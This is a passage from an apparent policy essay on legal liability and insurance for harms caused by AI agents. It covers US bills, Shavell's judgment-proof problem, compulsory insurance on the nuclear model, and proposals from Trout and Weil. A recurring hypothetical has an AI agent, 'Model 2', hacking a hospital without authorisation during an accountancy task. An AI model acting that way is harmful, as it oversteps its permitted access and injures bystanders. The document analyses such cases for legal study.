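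The standard may turn out to be harder to meet. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley announced a bill against "reckless" design. Recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk, which a developer that had never read the log could more easily deny. Hawley told a Senate hearing that the makers of a recklessly made AI product should be responsible if it were to "crash a hospital ER". At the same hearing, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability instead.

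Several Republican senators at the hearing worried more about falling behind China. Liability need not favour Chinese companies if it also applies to them when they operate in the United States. The AI LEAD Act, for example, would bar foreign developers from deploying AI systems there unless they appointed a US representative to receive legal claims. This requirement would be much harder to enforce against a foreign developer whose model weights anyone can download.

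#### The two drafts from the House

Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's draft Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act (full name from Targeted News Service) would make it easier for third parties to sue. It would therefore help claimants such as patients who never used Model 2. Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

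Even under strict liability, where the claimant need not prove carelessness, US courts can consider foreseeability when they decide whether a harm is within the scope of liability. The final bill should therefore provide that a developer can be liable even if it could not have foreseen the model's particular ability or how that ability would cause the injury.

The SAFE AI Act is mainly a plan for regulation. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. States could adopt stronger protections. In December 2026, the AI policy publication Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that developers would also be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

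The developer of Model 2 never intended an attack, but that would not protect it under such a rule. It might still argue that liability should cover only unintended actions that someone could have anticipated, so the bill would need to state expressly whether it covers unforeseeable actions too.

The Trump America AI Act, a federal discussion draft from March, does not go so far. *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, describes it as imposing a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. Defendants could therefore still argue that a harm was unforeseeable, though states could offer more protection.

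### Immunity in return for disclosure

Some legislators would protect developers more than current law does. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2081* (2025), known as the RISE Act, would give developers immunity when "learned professionals", such as doctors and lawyers, use their products to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish a model specification and a model card describing the product's training data, tests and limitations. They would also have to give professionals clear documentation of known failures and suitable uses.

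It is sensible to give developers immunity in exchange for disclosing their tools' weaknesses. Professionals already owe duties to their clients, but they can judge whether a tool suits a task only if they know its weaknesses. A developer that fears lawsuits may be reluctant to describe those weaknesses in writing, and immunity removes part of that fear.

Exchanging immunity for disclosure works less well for bystanders. Suppose Model 2's customer is an accountancy firm and the model attacks the hospital while preparing a client's accounts. The immunity covers "errors" during professional services and is not expressly limited to claims by clients. The patients would argue that breaking into a hospital is not an error in accountancy. If a court disagreed, the patients could lose their state law claims because of a disclosure made to someone else.

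The developer would lose its immunity if it were reckless, or if it discovered a new and material failure, did not update its documents within 30 days, and so caused a later injury. If the log entry of 1 May counts as a discovery, the developer had until 31 May, and the attack came a month after that. But the word "discovers" suggests actual knowledge, which would reward a developer for leaving its logs unread. Changing it to "discovers or should have discovered", and limiting the immunity to claims by the professional's clients, would keep most of the exchange without giving up the patients' protection.

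### Contract instead of tort

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who advised the White House in 2025, would limit or eliminate most tort liability for developers of general-purpose models. He thinks contracts can allocate many losses better, because the companies involved know their own business and can agree in advance who bears which risk. He also thinks judges and juries are badly placed to decide highly technical questions, and he doubts that the threat of lawsuits makes companies safer.

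Ball also argues that liability limited by statute to catastrophes will spread, because lawyers will gradually persuade courts to treat more ordinary events as catastrophic. The ARCH Act gives this concern some support, since lawyers could argue for years about which assets are important enough for their loss to be "debilitating" to a state.

His argument holds for losses that customers suffer. A business that buys access to Model 2 can ask for a warranty, pay less for a riskier service or choose another supplier, so it does not need a court to write those terms.

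The patients, however, have no contract with anyone who chose Model 2. A customer might bargain on their behalf if it expected to pay for their injuries, because it would then want the developer to reimburse it. But if the attack was unforeseeable, the customer was probably not careless and owes the patients nothing, so it has no reason to pay the developer for more safety. A contract can pass liability from one company to another only if someone is liable to the patients in the first place.

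Ball accepts that contracts do not deal with catastrophic risks and some other harms to third parties, and he has suggested compromises. Under one, an industry or public body would write standards, and developers that met them would be largely protected from lawsuits. The Fulcrum describes a federal framework with a similar aim. It opposes open-ended liability and would not hold developers responsible when third parties misuse their tools. This exemption would not directly protect the developer in the hospital case, because nobody misused Model 2.

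Standards could make a developer's duties clearer, particularly if a public body wrote them. But a standard cannot require a test for a danger its drafters have not thought of. If compliance were a complete defence, a developer that met every standard would be protected even if its own agents could have found the danger in an afternoon. The EU defence would fail on those facts. If compliance were only evidence of care, as it usually is in US negligence law, the developer would get credit for following the standard, but the patients could still show that it had failed to run an obvious further search.

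## Making developers able to pay

Even if a legislature barred developers from arguing that nobody could have known of a danger, they might not change what they do, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. If a model causes $2 billion of harm and its developer has $600 million, the developer would pay only $600 million even under the ARCH Act's strict liability for catastrophes, and the victims would bear the other $1.4 billion.

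### How limited assets weaken liability

Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might have to pay $100,000. That person can lose only $30,000, so the other $70,000 has no deterrent effect. People and companies in this position take too little care and engage in risky activities they would avoid if they had to pay for all the harm.

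In the earlier audit example, a $10 million audit cut the chance of $2 billion of harm from 2% to 0.8%, which was clearly worthwhile for a developer that could pay. It saves a developer with $600 million only

(2% − 0.8%) × $600 million = $7.2 million,

so that developer does not audit. Another $5 million of research, which would halve the remaining risk, would save it $2.4 million. Abolishing the development-risk defence would raise what this developer expects to pay, but neither precaution would become worth its cost. The audit pays for itself only if the developer has more than about $833 million to lose, and the research only above $1.25 billion.

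Shavell finds the problem less severe under negligence, because a careful company escapes liability. In the example, if a careless developer is liable for the whole loss, the audit saves it $12 million, so the developer goes ahead with the audit. But if the court makes the developer pay only for the harm that the audit would have prevented, the saving falls back to $7.2 million.

For most accidents, probably only smaller developers would be unable to pay. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considers which AI companies could survive a $20 billion judgment, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. (Trout works for an AI insurer, which did not fund the research.) He thinks it extremely unlikely that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon would be unable to pay, but quite plausible that many start-ups would be. He was unsure about Anthropic,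 but it has grown so much since 2025 that it could probably pay now.

AI-automated research could make the problem more common, since it may let a company with few staff and little money build a dangerous model. A rich company can also limit what it has at stake, for example by releasing each model through a separate subsidiary. Claimants would then have to persuade a court to make the parent company pay.

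A legislature could require developers to have a minimum level of assets. Shavell objects that this shuts out some companies that ought to operate. A chemical plant might have a chance of causing millions of dollars of harm, but one so small that the expected loss is only $100,000. If the law required $2 million in assets, an owner who had less would have to close, even if willing to pay the $100,000.

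### What compulsory insurance changes

Insurance lets a company pay for the expected loss without owning enough to pay for the worst one. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, this person expects to pay $1,000, a tenth of the expected harm. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000, half of the expected harm.

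Few people in this position would buy enough insurance voluntarily. In the 1986 example, a person with $30,000 who bought $100,000 of cover would spend 70% of the premium insuring against debts they could not have paid.

Compulsory insurance makes companies more careful only if insurers can see how careful they are. Suppose the developer with $600 million has to buy $2 billion of cover. If the insurer checks for the audit, auditing lowers the fair premium from $40 million to $16 million, so the developer spends the $10 million to audit. If the insurer cannot tell whether the audit took place, the premium is the same either way, and the developer, being fully covered, has no reason to audit. Shavell shows that compulsory insurance can then lead to less care than no insurance.

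An insurer could easily confirm that a developer runs a particular test or restricts its agents' network access, but it would find it harder to judge whether the staff who approve an agent's summaries understand them.

### The nuclear precedent

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the US insurance scheme for nuclear accidents, which was created by a 1957 law and later amended. The owner of a reactor assumes all liability for damage to the public, which lawyers call channelling, so victims do not have to work out whether a supplier was at fault. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must also waive most of its legal defences.

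The money for each accident comes in layers.

| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Payments after the accident from the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
| A 5% surcharge on those payments | Brings the total to about $16.3 billion |
| Anything further | Congress decides |

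Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. Insurance for a site cost about $1.5 million on average in 2025, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The largest payout so far, about $71 million, followed the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, so the industry has never had to use the pooled layer.

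Critics call the cap on liability a subsidy. The 2011 Fukushima disaster involved three reactors and caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar accident in the US would be capped at $47.8 billion. Supporters answer that victims have an assured source of money, which ordinary lawsuits might not provide.

The pooled layer does more to compensate victims than to improve safety. Each owner pays the same amount per reactor wherever the accident happens, so an owner of one reactor bears only about 1% of the pooled cost of its own accident. Inspections probably do more to encourage care. Trout reports that the insurers' engineers inspect each site and can add a surcharge to its premium, and that their ratings correlate with the regulator's findings.

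### Applying the nuclear model to AI

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar scheme for developers of the most advanced models. It would cover "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer alone would be liable, up to a cap and regardless of fault, and would have to carry insurance.

He defends the cap by arguing that bankruptcy already limits what a developer pays, so a cap set well above the developer's assets, together with compulsory insurance, would increase the amount available to victims. He expects that raising liability above roughly $200 billion would make companies do less AI work without making them much more careful. He also argues that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risk. An insurance premium makes them pay for that risk before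 an accident, whatever they believe about it.

If another company had supplied Model 1 in the hospital case, exclusive liability would mean that the patients would not have to argue about which model introduced the defect. But the supplier would no longer have liability as an incentive to make Model 1 safer.

The nuclear industry's pooled layer would be harder to copy. Five leading developers would each have to promise $3 billion to match its $15 billion, which some could afford but a small developer could not.

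Trout later set out how a good insurance requirement would work. It would require only a few leading developers to carry cover, of at least about $2 billion, and only for specified catastrophic risks. Insurers could not exclude attacks on critical infrastructure, and developers could not insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. Insurers told him that they might cover a few hundred million dollars for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the amount insured, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber insurance. He expects little or no cover to be available much above $500 million. Governments would therefore have to encourage developers to form a mutual (an insurer that its customers own) or force insurers to offer cover jointly.

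### Can insurers price an ability that nobody has foreseen?

Insurers set most premiums using records of past claims, and no such records exist for an undiscovered capability. Trout compares how insurers have dealt with other rare disasters and concludes that they do fairly well with dangers they recognise but cannot measure precisely, and very badly with dangers they have not considered.

Nuclear accidents are an example of the first kind. A 1981 study used insurance premiums to infer that insurers expected a serious reactor accident about once in 400 years of operation. The latest government-commissioned estimate at the time was once in 20,000 years, but accident data later showed that the insurers had been closer. Terrorism is an example of the second kind. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers typically covered terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge.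 The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and they then quickly excluded terrorism or raised their prices.

By these standards, an insurer in 2027 could probably put a rough price on the risk of unauthorised hacking by AI agents, because such hacking has already happened. The insurer could only account for kinds of harm that nobody has imagined by charging more for uncertainty in general.

An AI insurer could still require precautions. Cyber insurers already refuse cover to some companies that lack basic security measures, without predicting how a hacker would get in. An AI insurer could similarly insist that the developer limit its agents' network access and search their logs.

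Insurance would do less to encourage developers to invent new tests. A developer that spends $5 million on a test for hidden dangers gets a lower premium only if the insurer believes the test works. Trout suggests requiring insurers to look systematically for new threats, which would help them judge whether such tests work. Even crude pricing, based for instance on the size of a developer's operations, would make the developer consider some of the risk when it decides how much work to do. But it would not reward the developer for doing the same amount of work more safely.

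### How insurers responded in 2025 and 2026

By 2024 Swiss Re and a few other large insurers were warning about "silent AI", the possibility that ordinary policies cover AI accidents because their wording does not mention AI. In 2025 Trout observed that insurers were writing more exclusions. Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for American insurers, produced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. These define it as a trained system that can create content or responses, including code, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. That definition would almost certainly include Model 2.

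One of these exclusions removes cover for bodily injury and property damage. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes a lawyer who has seen insurers increasingly ask state regulators for permission to use such exclusions. Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* puts outright refusals below 1%. Berkley, another insurer, introduced an exclusion it calls "absolute", though Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026) notes that cyber or property policies may still cover some losses.

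Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that in the autumn most insurers' policies still did not mention AI, even to exclude it, and that the market had no clear standard. In October the head of the insurance broker Marsh warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

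These exclusions also affect businesses that only use AI. In the hospital case, they could leave Model 2's customer without cover, so the patients would have one fewer defendant able to pay. Even without them, private insurers could not cover the largest losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that catastrophes costing the low tens of billions of dollars would strain the private market, and that larger ones are almost uninsurable.

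### Weil's proposal for punitive damages

Some disasters would be too large for any company or insurer to pay for, and the worst might leave no courts to hear a claim. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes charging developers for such risks in advance. When a model causes a smaller, related accident, the court would add punitive damages (a sum on top of compensation) to reflect the risk of the larger disaster.

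Suppose that releasing a model carries a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 trillion loss. The expected loss is $1 million, which the developer would otherwise ignore. Suppose also that the release has a 1% chance of causing a related accident, such as an attack on a hospital, with $100 million of harm. To make the developer expect to pay the missing $1 million, the court has to add

$1 million ÷ 1% = $100 million

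to the award for the smaller accident. The developer would then owe $200 million. Before release, it would expect to pay 1% of that, or $2 million, which equals the expected harm from both risks.

If the chance of the disaster is one in a thousand, the expected loss is $1 billion and the court has to add $100 billion to the award. Most developers could not pay that, so the judgment-proof problem returns. A developer with $20 billion could pay the full extra award only if the chance of the disaster were below about one in 5,000. No one has data that would reliably distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk, but the extra award would be a thousand times larger for the second.

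#### Legal obstacles

Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* acknowledges two large obstacles in US law. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, so they are not available for ordinary carelessness or under strict liability. There is also no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. Weil argues that courts have the power to change both rules, and that doing so would fit the purpose of punitive damages, which is to deter conduct when compensation alone is too small to deter it. But courts could not make the change for AI alone, so he thinks legislation is more likely.

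A statute would still have to comply with the US Constitution. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy the Due Process Clause. The $100 million award in the example equals the compensation, so its size might be acceptable. The $100 billion award is a thousand times the compensation and would almost certainly fail. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court added that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for harming people who are not part of the case. A defendant would argue that this rule applies even more strongly to people who were never harmed.

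#### Accidents that give no warning

The proposal also depends on smaller accidents happening first, and Weil accepts that it would work poorly if developers expected few of them. He would therefore also require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities, so that a developer would have to persuade an insurer to provide cover before training or release. He still combined the two ideas in a talk that Harvard College (2026) advertised for February 2026.

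Developers might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. For example, the developer of Model 2 could block the model's access to every hospital without making it less likely to attack a power grid. Weil answers that the size of the award should depend heavily on whether precautions against the smaller accident would also reduce the larger risk. This refinement is sensible, but it requires the court to estimate another quantity.

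In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout doubts that courts could find suitable smaller accidents, or that developers would learn much from such indirect penalties. Trout proposes that the government insure these disasters and charge each developer a premium based on its risk. Developers would pay before any accident, which avoids the constitutional limit on punitive awards. However, the government would still have to estimate the chance of a disaster, which is the hardest part of the problem.

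### Compensation funds and liability caps

A compensation fund can pay victims even when no company is liable. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) proposes "AI guarantee schemes", funded at least partly by the AI industry and modelled on the schemes that protect customers when a bank fails. The AI schemes would cover unforeseeable harm, and claims that are too expensive or complex to win in court. Erdélyi and Erdélyi prefer this to extending strict liability to such harm, which they think would discourage innovation.

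The European Union's 2024 Directive allows something similar. Under Article 8(5), if victims go uncompensated because no company can be held liable under the Directive, or because the liable companies are insolvent, a country may use an existing compensation scheme for that sector or create one, preferably without public money. The wording seems to cover patients who lose because the developer proves the development-risk defence, but it does not oblige any country to help them.

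A fund does little to encourage care if every developer pays the same. Suppose five developers share its costs equally, and one of them could spend $5 million to prevent $8 million of harm. Its own contributions would fall by only $1.6 million, so it would not spend the money. The fund could charge riskier developers more, but it would face the same difficulty as an insurer in judging which developers are riskier. It could also reclaim its payments from a liable developer, which would preserve the incentive up to the value of that developer's assets.

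EU law also rules out the bargain at the centre of the nuclear scheme. Under Article 15 of the 2024 Directive, neither a contract nor national law may limit or exclude a company's liability to an injured person. The 1985 Directive had let countries cap total liability for injuries from the same defect, and Germany set its cap at €85 million. Germany could still adopt the compulsory insurance and the fund in Trout's scheme, but it could not cap what the developer owed the Munich patients or make the developer the only company liable. The EU would have to make an exception, as it has for nuclear accidents covered by international treaties.

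### If the developer in the hospital case is small

Suppose the California patients' injuries come to $200 million and the developer of Model 2 has only $50 million. For the table, suppose also that the developer is liable, though a fund might pay even if it were not.

| Remedy | What the patients could collect | Effect on the developer's precautions |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | Weak, because it has only $50 million to lose |
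| Minimum assets of $200 million | Everything, if the money is still there | Stronger, unless the rule keeps the developer out of the market |
| Compulsory insurance for $200 million | Everything | Stronger if the insurer can check them; otherwise possibly weaker |
| Punitive damages | Still $50 million | None, because the developer already stands to lose everything |
| Fund with equal contributions | Up to the fund's limit | Very little |
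| Fund with risk-based contributions | Up to the fund's limit | Some, if the fund can judge the risk |

Compulsory insurance is the most promising remedy for this developer, since it would pay the patients in full and could also make the developer more careful. A fund would mainly compensate the patients. Punitive damages could influence a developer with tens of billions of dollars, particularly in California, which does not let companies insure against them, but they would not be available to the Munich patients.
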